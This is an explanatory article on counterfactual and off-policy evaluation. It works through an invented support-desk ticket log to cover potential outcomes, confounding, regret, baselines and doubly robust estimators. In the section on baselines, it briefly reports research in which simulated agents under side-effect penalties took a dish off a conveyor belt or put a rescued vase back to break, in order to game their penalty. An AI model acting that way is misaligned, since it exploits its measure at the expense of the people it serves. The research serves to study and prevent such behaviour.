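# Counterfactual evaluation of actions an agent never took

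## What the record of a single decision leaves out

Counterfactual evaluation compares an action that someone took with other actions they could have taken instead. Doctors do it when they ask whether a different drug would have worked better, and courts do it when they ask whether a patient would have fallen ill without the drug. The comparison is hard because an evaluator can usually find out what followed from the chosen action, but has no record of what would have followed from the others. As EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* points out, people often remain quite unsure what would have happened otherwise, even after they have acted.

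Suppose a software assistant on a customer support desk can either answer a customer's request for help (a ticket) or escalate it to a human specialist. If the assistant answers a hard ticket about a billing error and the error remains, the support team knows that answering failed, but the log has no record of whether a specialist would have fixed the error.

### Potential outcomes

The context is whatever the assistant can see when it chooses an action, here the text of the ticket and its difficulty. The reward is a number that scores the result, here 1 if the customer's problem goes away and 0 if it does not. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each context. One policy is to escalate every hard ticket, and another is to answer each easy ticket with probability 0.9 and escalate it otherwise. *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019)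 defines the value of a policy as the average reward it would bring over the contexts that come up.

A potential outcome, written Y(a), is the outcome a case would have under action a. Each ticket has two, Y(answer) and Y(escalate), and the record shows only the one for the action the assistant chose. Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton (2025), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings*, write the recorded outcome of case i as Y(aᵢ), where aᵢ is the action that case received. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under a different action. For example, "Had the assistant escalated this ticket, the specialist would have solved it" is the claim that Y(escalate) = 1 for a ticket the assistant answered.

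The effect of escalating a ticket, compared with answering it, is Y(escalate) − Y(answer). Here is how that looks for three tickets:

| Ticket | Action taken | Y(answer) | Y(escalate) | Effect of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer | 1 | ? | ? |
| B | Answer | 0 | ? | ? |
| C | Escalate | ? | 1 | ? |

The last column has no numbers, and adding more tickets would not fill it. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* observes that with two actions, at least half of the information needed for an individual effect is missing. With five actions, four-fifths would be missing. In the section's medical example, a patient called Joyce receives the standard treatment and lives another four years, and nobody learns that she would have died after one year if she had had the new surgery.

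If solving the problem is all that counts, the table does show that escalation could not have done better on ticket A, which already scored 1, the highest possible score. Escalation might have done better on ticket B.

Writing Y(escalate) for a ticket assumes that its outcome depends only on what the assistant does with that ticket. Zenati and colleagues list this among their conditions and call it "no interference". A support desk could easily violate it. If the assistant escalated everything, the specialists' queue would grow, and each ticket in it would get less attention than an escalated ticket gets now. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe a version of this problem in ad auctions on the search engine Bing. Several advertisers bid in each auction, so the experimenters could not cleanly put some advertisers under a new system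 and leave the others under the old one.

### Why more observation of the same case does not help

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit (the person, ticket or object that receives the action), so nobody can observe the action's effect on that unit.

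Better records do not solve this problem. The desk could keep the full transcript of ticket B, survey the customer and check the account a month later, but this would only add detail about what happened after the assistant answered.

Another remedy is to try the other action afterwards, by escalating ticket B once the answer has failed. Holland set out two conditions for this to work. The first is temporal stability, which means that the response to an action must not depend on when the action is taken. The second is causal transience, which means that the first action must wear off and leave the unit as it was. A light switch satisfies both well enough that most people will say they know what it does after flicking it on and off. The conditions fail for a nine-year-old who has spent a year on one arithmetic programme, because the child cannot go back and spend the same year on another.

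Ticket B is closer to the child than to the switch. The customer has already read a wrong answer, perhaps changed some settings because of it, and probably lost patience. The specialist can also see what has already failed. If the specialist solves the ticket, the desk learns the result of answering first and escalating second, which is a third course of action with its own potential outcome.

Holland saw two ways forward, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to treat different units, or the same unit at different times, as interchangeable. Laboratory scientists do this when they prepare two samples until the samples look identical in every relevant respect. The other gives up on the single unit and asks about the average over a population:

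average effect = E[Y(escalate)] − E[Y(answer)]

where E stands for the average over all the tickets. The gain is that different tickets can inform the two terms. Tickets that the assistant escalated carry information about the first, and tickets that it answered carry information about the second. How good that information is depends on how the assistant decided which ticket got which action.

### A thousand tickets, and a reversal

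Here is an invented log of 1,000 tickets, half of them easy and half hard.

| | Answered: tickets | Answered: solved | Escalated: tickets | Escalated: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 405 (90%) | 50 | 48 (96%) |
| Hard | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| All | 550 | 445 (81%) | 450 | 288 (64%) |

Escalating solves a larger share of both easy tickets (96% to 90%) and hard ones (60% to 40%) than answering does. A manager who reads only the bottom row will still conclude that the assistant should escalate less, because the overall rates are 81% for answering and 64% for escalating.

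Of the 550 tickets the assistant answered, 450 were easy, so the 81% is mostly the success rate for easy tickets. Of the 450 it escalated, 400 were hard, so the 64% is mostly the success rate for hard ones. The bottom row therefore compares the two actions on very different mixes of tickets.

In Holland's notation, the 81% is the average of Y(answer) over the tickets the assistant chose to answer. Calculating the average effect requires the average over all the tickets, including the 400 hard ones the assistant escalated, so using the 81% in its place is a mistake. Holland called the difference between the two raw averages, here 17 percentage points in favour of answering, the *prima facie* effect, and stressed that it does not in general equal the true average effect.

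This distortion is called confounding, and it occurs when something the comparison leaves out affected both the choice and the outcome. In the ticket log, the omitted factor is difficulty. The assistant was more likely to escalate harder problems, which were also less likely to be resolved whoever dealt with them. When confounding is strong enough to reverse a comparison, statisticians call the reversal Simpson's paradox.

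Bottou and colleagues reprint a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients in each group. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors knew the size of the stones and tended to use the less invasive procedure on milder cases, which made it look better than it was.

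Splitting the table by difficulty gives the right direction for the tickets if difficulty was the only confounder. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a doctor who gives one of two treatments to the patients he considers sicker. They say an analyst can still draw causal conclusions if the analyst knows or can reasonably assume how the doctor chose, and has data on the characteristics the doctor used. Suppose the support assistant also tended to escalate tickets from customers who sounded angry, and the log does not include tone. Angry customers may be harder to satisfy, and if so, even the 60% for escalated hard tickets understates what escalation can do.

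Bottou and colleagues found this problem in Bing's logs. They took 2,000 results pages on which the existing model gave the top advertisement a low chance of a click, and 2,000 on which it gave a high one. Users clicked the second advertisement on 6.2% of the first set and 7.5% of the second, which suggested that a strong top advertisement helped the one below it. But the pattern reversed when they split the pages by the second advertisement's own estimated chance of a click. Where that estimate was low, users clicked it on 5.1% of pages in the first set and 4.8% in the second. Where it was high, the rates were 18.1% and 15.6%. Their best guess was that some users had come to buy something and clicked more on everything. They also warned that unknown confounders could reverse the conclusion again.

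We cannot tell from the numbers alone when to split the tickets and when to combine them. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, treats the choice between the combined table and the split one as a causal question that statistical criteria cannot settle. Knowing the order of events helps. Difficulty is fixed before the assistant chooses, but how long the customer waits for a reply depends partly on that choice. Splitting the tickets by waiting time would therefore remove some of the effect that the desk wants to measure.

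Randomising the decision prevents this problem. If a coin toss determines which tickets the assistant escalates, the choice is unrelated to difficulty, tone or anything else about the ticket, including things nobody recorded. Most logs do not come from randomised decisions, so correcting them requires off-policy evaluation, which reweights or models the recorded cases.

### Three questions an evaluator may be asking

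"Was that the right call?" can mean at least three things: whether the case turned out well, whether another action would have done better in that case, or which action does better in similar cases.

The desk can see from the record whether a case turned out well, but that doesn't show whether the choice was good. A hard ticket can stay unsolved after it is escalated, even though escalating is the better action on these numbers.

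This mistake matters for AI because some proposals train systems on people's hindsight verdicts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have already trained chatbots on feedback that simulated evaluators gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the user's decision. If such verdicts are based only on whether things went well, the system learns which actions tend to precede good results, and in the ticket log that action is answering.

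Whether another action would have done better in this case is the hardest of the three questions. Lawyers apply a "but for" test, asking, for example, whether a patient would have stayed healthy but for a drug. Dawid and Musio discuss a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the individual cases. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the 80mg dose, and it found that the plaintiffs could not establish the individual claim in either of the two test cases. Dawid and Musio point out that the individual claim is odd because the woman is already known to have taken the drug and developed diabetes, so no further event is left to discover. It remains uncertain whether the drug caused her diabetes, because that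 depends on what would have happened if she had not taken it.

Even accurate averages don't show what the other action would have done for a particular ticket. Among hard tickets, answering solves 40% and escalating solves 60%. Escalation might solve every hard ticket that answering would solve, plus another fifth of the hard tickets. Or the specialists might solve a largely different set and fail on some tickets that a direct answer would have solved. Both possibilities fit the same log, because it never shows both outcomes for the same ticket. Holland warned that if effects vary a great deal from unit to unit, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about, however carefully they estimate it. Splitting the tickets into finer groups doesn't fully solve this problem. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* describes reversals as a risk whenever people draw conclusions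 across levels, including from a subgroup to an individual.

The easier causal question is which action does better in cases like this one, and it is usually the one a decision-maker needs answered. John Stuart Mill remarked in 1843 that it is usually much easier to find out what a given cause does than what caused a given result. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) cites this remark and criticizes statisticians for mostly ignoring it. Dawid and Musio go further and argue that the easier question can be answered without counterfactuals. Two forecasts of what happens to such tickets are enough, one if the assistant answers and one if it escalates, provided each is based on data not biased by confounding.

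Even so, an answer drawn from a log is about the period the log covers. Agarwal and Kakade describe evaluating a policy as asking what would have happened if that policy had been in use when the data came in. If the desk launches a new product next month and different kinds of hard tickets start arriving, 60% against 40% may still be correct for last month but a poor guide to what the assistant should do after the launch.

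## Choosing what to compare the action with

In the log, escalating solves 60% of the hard tickets and answering solves 40%. Anyone who judges answering by these figures has already decided, perhaps without noticing, what the alternative was, whose information counts, what the assistant does if its first action fails, and when to stop counting. An evaluator who decides differently can reach the opposite verdict on the same choice.

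### The alternative

Answering solves 40% of hard tickets. If 10% would be resolved without a reply (an invented figure), answering beats doing nothing by 30 percentage points. The assistant's usual practice was to answer 100 hard tickets and escalate 400, which solved 280 of the 500, or 56%. Answering does 16 points worse than that practice and 20 points worse than escalating, the better of the two actions.

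The right alternative depends on why someone is asking. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define harm as how much better off a person would have been under a default action, and they let the default vary with the question. They suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo to assess the harm it causes, and comparing a negligent medical decision with standard clinical policy.

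Doing nothing can be a terrible baseline, though it may seem neutral. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash, so almost any driving looks good by comparison.

When an action is compared with doing nothing, it also matters when the inaction begins. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studied penalties meant to stop an AI agent from disturbing its surroundings while it does a task. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because an eaten dish counted as a change. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected its reward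 and then put the vase back to break when the baseline was the state that would have followed if it had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed both incentives, though delayed effects required a further correction.

### Two kinds of regret

Regret measures how far an action fell short of the best one available. "Best" can mean best as things turned out or best as things looked beforehand, and these give two different quantities. Write c for the chosen action and I for the information available when the decision-maker chose it:

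outcome regret = max Y(a) − Y(c)

decision regret = max E[Y(a) | I] − E[Y(c) | I]

Here max picks the highest value among the available actions, and the vertical bar means "given".

A decision-maker can choose between a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 20 with probability 0.2, and a safe option that always pays 2. The gamble is the better choice because its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If she takes it and loses, her outcome regret is 2 − (−20) = 22, but her decision regret is 4 − 4 = 0.

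| | Gamble would win (0.8) | Gamble would lose (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble pays | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Safe option pays | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Better of the two | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Outcome regret of gambling | 0 | 22 | 4.4 |
| Outcome regret of playing safe | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |

The 8.4 is what someone whose forecasts are always correct would average. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, calls such a person a clairvoyant. Without such forecasts, nobody can average more than 4, so even the best possible decision-maker has an expected outcome regret of 4.4.

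Playing safe has a decision regret of 2 and an average outcome regret of 4.4 + 2 = 6.4. Over many repetitions, outcome regret ranks the two choices correctly, because both averages include the same unavoidable 4.4. In a single case, it can rank them backwards. Someone who plays safe when the gamble would have lost has an outcome regret of 0, although she made the worse decision.

The same distinction arises in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), which uses regret to predict which of two stretches of behaviour a person would prefer. V*(s) is the expected total reward from situation s if the agent acts as well as possible from there on. Q*(s, a) is the expected total if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. For a world without chance, the paper defines regret as V*(s) minus the sum of the reward the agent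 received and the value of the situation it ended up in. Applied to the gamble, this formula gives 4 − (−20) = 24 after a loss and 4 − 10 = −6 after a win, so the result still depends on luck. The loss gives 24 rather than 22 because the comparison is with the 4 she could expect, not the 2 the safe option would have paid. To remove luck, the paper uses V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is decision regret. For the gamble, this is 0 whether she wins or loses.

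### What was known then, or what is known now

People tend to judge decisions by their results even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) argue in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information which arrives after a decision is "irrelevant to the quality of the decision". Someone can follow the rule "gamble at these odds" in future decisions, but can't follow "gamble when you are going to win" without knowing the result in advance.

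Incentives are another reason to judge by earlier information. Suppose a firm penalises its staff whenever they lose money. Over 100 choices like the one above, gambling would earn 400 on average and playing safe would earn 200. But gambling would also lead to about 20 penalties and playing safe to none, so staff would soon play safe. The firm might never notice the lost income, because it may not find out how the untaken gambles would have ended.

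It also seems unfair to blame people for what they could not have known. The US Supreme Court addressed this in *Barnes v. Felix*, a case about a police officer who used deadly force during a traffic stop. According to *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis*, a commentary on the case, the justices warned against using hindsight to second-guess officers' split-second decisions. But the Court also refused to consider only the moment of the threat. Justice Kagan's opinion (2025) requires courts to assess the "totality of the circumstances", and SCOTUSblog reports her stressing that the inquiry "has no time limit". What an officer knew includes what he learned in the minutes before the threat. The Court left open whether his own part in creating the danger should count.

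Baron and Hershey accept that an evaluator who does not know what odds the decision-maker faced can treat a bad result as some evidence that the odds were bad. A space-shuttle accident, for example, is a reasonable ground for suspecting a bad decision. Once the evaluator knows everything the decision-maker knew, the result no longer provides such evidence.

Outcomes can also improve the estimate of the odds. Suppose the 0.8 came from eight wins in ten earlier gambles. After one more loss, the record is eight wins in eleven, and the gamble's average falls to (80 − 60) / 11, or about 1.8. The safe option gives 2, so the next person should take it. If the 0.8 came from 800 wins in 1,000 gambles, one more loss lowers the average only from 4 to about 3.98. If 0.8 was the best estimate anyone could have made at the time, the new estimate doesn't make the earlier choice a mistake in either case.

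### When the missing information was cheap

Choosing a comparison is harder when the decision-maker could have known more. Suppose she could have paid 1 for a test that reveals whether the gamble will win, but she skipped it, gambled and lost. Testing first and then choosing would have brought 8.4 − 1 = 7.4 on average.

If the evaluator compares only the gamble and the safe option, using what the agent knew, the agent's decision regret is still 0, and she can plead ignorance even though she chose not to run the test. But the test was also an available action, and including it raises her decision regret to 7.4 − 4 = 3.4. It is still 3.4 when the gamble wins and someone judging by the result would find nothing to criticise.

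An evaluator can therefore condemn her using only the earlier information, provided they apply it to her decision not to look. Later information helps in a different way, because people often discover that a test existed by investigating after a loss. Whether she should have used the test still depends on what it cost and what she could have expected from it. A test that is right nine times in ten, whether the gamble will win or lose, is worth about 3.3. No information about this gamble can be worth more than 4.4, so she would have been right to refuse a test priced at 5, even if the gamble then lost.

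American courts faced a real version of this after two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York met a gale in March 1928 and two of the barges sank. The tugs' owner argued, according to the trial court's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), that neither the weather nor the barometer had looked bad until the tugs were far past the Delaware breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The cargo owners pointed to storm forecasts broadcast by radio on 8 March, which the tugs could not receive because they lacked effective sets. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs responsible in *The Tj Hooper* (1932).

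Some tugs carried radios at the time and others did not, so the owner could not easily be blamed for breaking with custom. Hand refused to treat custom as the test. He wrote, in a passage Whitney reprints in notes for an economics course, that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Usual practice is a poor comparison when it is itself careless. The court did not need hindsight to find fault, because the forecasts went out before the storm. An owner whose tug sailed without a radio that month and met fair weather had taken the same risk but was not sued.

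### What the agent does next

Suppose a specialist can solve half of the hard tickets that a direct answer fails to solve. If the assistant always escalates those failures, answering first solves 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of hard tickets, compared with 60% for escalating at once. If it closes them instead, answering first solves only 40%. If it escalates a fraction p of them, answering first solves 0.4 + 0.3p of hard tickets, so it beats escalating at once only if p is above two-thirds.

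Philosophers have argued over this choice since the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the standard case, in which Professor Procrastinate has to decide whether to review a student's paper. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student finds a mediocre reviewer and gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student gets no offer. This is what would happen if she agreed, because she would freely put it off. Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do, while actualists say she ought to decline, because declining leads to the better result given what she would do if she agreed.

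The right comparison depends on what the evaluation is for. A support desk deciding whether to let the assistant answer hard tickets next month, with no power to change how it follows up, should assume the follow-up that would actually happen. If the desk is reviewing how the assistant handles tickets from start to finish, it should assume the best possible follow-up. Otherwise, poor follow-up can make a bad choice earlier in the ticket look justified. In Knox and colleagues' notation, V* and Q* assume the best possible continuation, while V and Q labeled with a policy's name assume that the agent follows that policy.

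Some penalties for side effects assume that the agent does nothing after the action in question. Lindner and colleagues object that, under this assumption, an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing. They also discuss an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If the door stayed open, the wind would knock over a vase. The agent receives the full penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door.

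### How far ahead to count

If specialists reply the next day, escalation has solved no hard tickets after an hour, while answering has solved up to 40% of them. After a week, escalation has solved 60% and answering 40%.

Stopping the comparison early favours actions whose harm comes late. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact one step later and breaks two steps after that. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another that scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. Over that short period, the first car has the higher total reward because only the second has been penalised for touching the wall.

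Waiting longer before comparing outcomes captures more of the action's consequences, but also more of everything else that affects them. Lindner and colleagues note that where small disturbances grow, almost any action leads to a very different world from doing nothing, and most of the differences are of no interest. An evaluator can stop at a fixed date and add an estimate of how good the situation is by then, as Knox and colleagues do by including the value of the final state. The car about to crash then correctly scores badly, but the score depends on how accurate the estimate is.

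### One case or an average

In the case where the gamble lost, playing safe would have been better by 22, but on average the gamble is better by 2. An evaluator has to decide whether to compare the actions in that one case or on average. When more than one kind of chance is involved, even one case may have no single alternative result. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a test environment for side effects, therefore compares a range of simulated futures that include the agent's actions with a range that leaves them out.

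Counting how often an action did better is also different from averaging. If the loss were 40 instead of 20, the gamble would average 0, which is worse than the safe option, but it would still beat the safe option four times in five.

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that counting cases can lead a decision-maker to prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Its example uses three invented options for patients with latent tuberculosis and scores the results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

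| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

Each of the three options averages 3.5. But strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of the patients, weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half, and no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. A doctor who switched whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could end up back at the option she started with. Comparing averages cannot lead her in a circle, because each option has a single average and those averages can be ranked.

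Two actions with the same average outcome can still differ in how many people they harm. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills, 10% of the total, would have lived without it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate as the share of individuals who do worse under the action with the better average, and warns that it can be large when effects vary widely.

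Richens and colleagues are right that many doctors would care about that 10%. But calculating it requires a causal model of how the treatments work, because trial results alone are not enough. The figure also depends on the default. If the default is treatment 2, treatment 1 can also be harmful, because it may fail to save someone whom treatment 2 would have cured.

### A template for stating the comparison

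An evaluator can write these choices down before looking at the results. For the support desk, suppose a ticket counts as solved in the log if the problem is gone within seven days, and the assistant does not follow up on failed answers.

| To settle | Ticket example |
|---|---|
| Action | Answer a hard ticket directly |
| Alternative | Escalate it at once |
| Information | The text and difficulty visible when the assistant chose |
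| What happens next | No follow-up if the answer fails |
| Outcome and horizon | Problem gone within seven days |
| One case or an average | Average over hard tickets like those in the log |

If difficulty was the only confounder, answering hard tickets directly and not following up solves 20 percentage points fewer of them within seven days than escalating at once. The decision regret of answering is then 0.20 per hard ticket. Both figures are averages over tickets like those in the log, given the text and difficulty the assistant could see.

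## Estimating untried choices from logged decisions

Suppose the desk is considering having the assistant escalate every ticket, and the manager wants to estimate what share would be solved, preferably without a month-long trial that would overload the specialists. The log of 1,000 tickets comes from a different policy, under which the assistant escalated 10% of the easy tickets and 80% of the hard ones. Most of the escalated tickets were therefore hard, so their 64% success rate is not a reliable estimate for all tickets. Off-policy evaluation means using decisions made under one policy, the logging policy, to estimate the value of another, the target policy.

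### Weighting the recorded tickets

The assistant escalated one easy ticket in ten, so each of those has to stand for ten easy tickets. It escalated four hard tickets in five, so each of those stands for 1.25. Counting every solved ticket that many times, and dividing by the number of tickets in the log, gives

(48 / 0.1 + 240 / 0.8) / 1,000 = (480 + 300) / 1,000 = 0.78

The 0.1 and 0.8 are propensities, the probabilities with which the logging policy chose an action in a given context. The method is called inverse propensity weighting because it divides by them. Agarwal and Kakade trace the method to a 1952 paper on sampling by Horvitz and Thompson.

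For "always answer", the estimate from the same log is (405 / 0.9 + 40 / 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.65. Escalating everything would therefore solve 13 percentage points more tickets than answering everything, although answering was 17 points ahead in the raw averages. The assistant's actual mixture of the two solved 73% of tickets.

For any target policy, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × rᵢ

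where Σ adds up the n records, xᵢ is the context of record i, aᵢ the action taken and rᵢ the reward. The target policy would choose that action with probability π(aᵢ|xᵢ), and the logging policy chose it with probability μ(aᵢ|xᵢ). The fraction is the record's weight. Under "always escalate", π is 1 for escalating and 0 for answering, so the answered tickets drop out. A policy that escalates every hard ticket and half of the easy ones would use some of them. Its weights are 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for an escalated easy ticket, 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for an answered easy ticket and 1.25 for an escalated hard one. The estimate is then (240 + 225 + 300) / 1,000 = 0.765, and the specialists would receive about 750 tickets instead of 1,000.

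The proof that weighting works takes a few lines. Fix a context x and let v(x, a) be the average reward that action a brings there. The logging policy picks a with probability μ(a|x), and the record then contributes its weight times a reward that averages v(x, a). Adding up over the actions, the expected contribution is

Σ μ(a|x) × [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × v(x, a) = Σ π(a|x) × v(x, a)

The logging probabilities cancel. The right-hand side is the average reward the target policy would earn in that context, and averaging it over contexts gives the policy's value. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many logs, though the estimate from any single log can be wrong.

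### What weighting assumes

The cancellation works only if the probability in the formula is the one the assistant used. If the desk wrongly believed the assistant escalated 20% of easy tickets, the easy part of the sum would shrink from 480 to 240 and the estimate would fall to 0.54.

Cancelling also requires support, which means the logging policy must have a nonzero propensity for every action the target policy would take. If the assistant had never escalated an easy ticket, the formula would still return an estimate, but it would be 0.30 because no logged escalations would represent the easy half. The weights should add up to about the number of records, so a sum far from that is a warning sign. Here they add up to 50 × 10 + 400 × 1.25 = 1,000, but without the easy escalations the sum would be only 500. Agarwal and Kakade note that when two policies systematically disagree on some fraction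 of the contexts, no estimator can in general avoid an error proportional to that fraction. An evaluator can then only set limits on the answer or bring in outside knowledge.

The proof also assumed no hidden confounding, because it used the same v(x, a) for tickets the assistant escalated and tickets it did not. Among tickets with the same recorded context, the escalated ones must be neither easier nor harder for specialists than the rest. A program that chooses using only the recorded context and a random number meets this condition automatically. In practice, people introduce unrecorded causes. Wang's lecture slides, *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*, give ad-hoc promotions and human operators who overrule the system as examples.

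Finally, cases must not affect one another. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) consider this assumption reasonable for a streaming service that shows each user one recommendation, but warn that it may fail on social platforms and in feeds with several slots. It is probably the weakest of the four assumptions for "always escalate", because the 0.78 describes what specialists achieve at their present workload, and escalating every case would increase that workload.

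### Predicting the outcomes instead

Another approach, which many papers call the direct method, is to fit a reward model that predicts the reward for each context and action, then average its predictions for the actions the target policy would take. This method needs no propensities, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the model.

Suppose an analyst fits a reward model that ignores difficulty. Its best prediction for any escalated ticket is 288 / 450 = 0.64, so its estimate for "always escalate" is also 0.64. The estimate would be the same with a million tickets in the same proportions. A model that includes difficulty predicts 0.96 for easy tickets and 0.60 for hard ones, so its average estimate for "always escalate" is 0.78.

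The missing variable is easy to spot when there are only two kinds of ticket. Real tickets consist of text, and a model of text can be wrong in ways that nobody notices. However, a reward model can make predictions for kinds of ticket that the assistant rarely escalated, and its estimates tend to vary less from log to log because it never divides by a small probability. Wang observes that the usual industrial methods for recommending products and predicting ad clicks are direct methods, and expects them to be substantially biased because real reward models are never exactly right.

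Ordinary fitting makes a model accurate for the tickets the assistant tended to escalate. Agarwal and Kakade suggest weighting each record by the same ratio π / μ when fitting the model, so that errors count most where the target policy would act. The model that ignores difficulty still gives one number for all tickets, but these weights change its best number from 0.64 to 0.78.

### Combining the two

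A doubly robust estimate starts from the reward model's average prediction and uses weighting to correct it. For each escalated ticket, the analyst subtracts the predicted result from the actual one and multiplies the difference by the ticket's weight.

The model that predicts 0.64 for everything gives a starting estimate of 0.64. Of the 50 easy tickets the assistant escalated, the model predicts that specialists would solve 32. They solved 48, which is 16 more, and with a weight of 10 this adds 160. Of the 400 hard tickets it escalated, the model predicts that they would solve 256. They solved 240, which is 16 fewer, and with a weight of 1.25 this subtracts 20. The correction is (160 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.14, so the corrected estimate is 0.64 + 0.14 = 0.78.

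The name comes from the fact that either of the two ingredients can be wrong. For a given context, let m be the model's prediction for escalating and v the true average, and let q be the propensity the analyst uses and p the true one. The assistant escalates with probability p, so the expected estimate is

m + (p / q) × (v − m)

The expression equals v if either the propensity or the model is right, however bad the other is. If the propensity is right, p / q = 1 and the expression becomes m + v − m = v. If the model is right, v − m = 0, so the expression is again v. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, prove both cases the same way for human rankings of chatbot answers.

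The ticket log illustrates all of this. "Wrong" below means that the analyst ignores difficulty and so uses a propensity of 0.45 and a prediction of 0.64 for every ticket.

| Propensities | Reward model | Model's average | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.64 | +0.14 | 0.78 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

In practice the model and the propensities will usually both be slightly wrong, and combining them still helps. Subtracting v from the expression above leaves an error of (m − v) × (1 − p / q), the model's error multiplied by a measure of the propensity's error. Suppose the analyst uses a propensity of 0.12 instead of 0.10 for easy tickets, and the model predicts 0.90 instead of 0.96. For easy tickets, weighting alone would be off by 0.16, the model alone by 0.06, and the doubly robust estimate by 0.01.

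None of this protects against hidden confounding. If the assistant escalates angry customers more often and the log doesn't record tone, both parts of the estimate will be wrong for the same reason. Fitting the reward model on the same tickets used to correct it can also cause trouble, because the model may have partly memorised their results. Agarwal and Kakade describe the usual remedy, which is to fit the model on one half of the log, correct it on the other half, swap the halves and average the two estimates.

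### How much the estimate could vary

If the assistant works for another month with the same policy and mix of tickets, it might well escalate 57 easy tickets rather than 50, since it escalates each with probability 0.1. If specialists solve 55 of the 57, plain weighting gives (550 + 300) / 1,000 = 0.85. Escalation works hardly any better than before, but the estimate has risen by seven points because each additional easy ticket that a specialist solves adds one percentage point.

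Self-normalised weighting reduces this problem by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records. In the second month the weights add up to 570 + 500 = 1,070, so the estimate is 850 / 1,070 = 0.79. In the original log the weights add up to 1,000, so the estimate stays at 0.78. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as having lower variance but a small bias.

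The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from one log to the next. If the solution rates in the table are the true ones, the standard errors for 1,000 tickets are roughly these:

| Way of estimating the value of "always escalate" | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.068 |
| Doubly robust, with the model that ignores difficulty | 0.029 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.023 |
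| Doubly robust, with an accurate model | 0.019 |
| Escalating all 1,000 tickets and counting | 0.013 |

Agarwal and Kakade split the variance of plain weighting into two parts, one from chance in the rewards and the other from chance in which contexts and actions were logged. For the tickets, chance in the rewards accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. Most of the rest comes from how many easy tickets the assistant happened to escalate, and even a crude reward model removes much of that variance.

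Clipping reduces variance by capping the weights. With a cap of 5, each escalated easy ticket counts five times instead of ten, and the estimate becomes (240 + 300) / 1,000 = 0.54. The standard error falls to 0.036, but the estimate is now too low by 0.24, and a larger log would not correct this. Dividing by the total of the capped weights gives 540 / 750 = 0.72, which is closer to the true value. The advertising study by Bottou and colleagues used a harsher version that sets large weights to zero, which would give 0.30 here.

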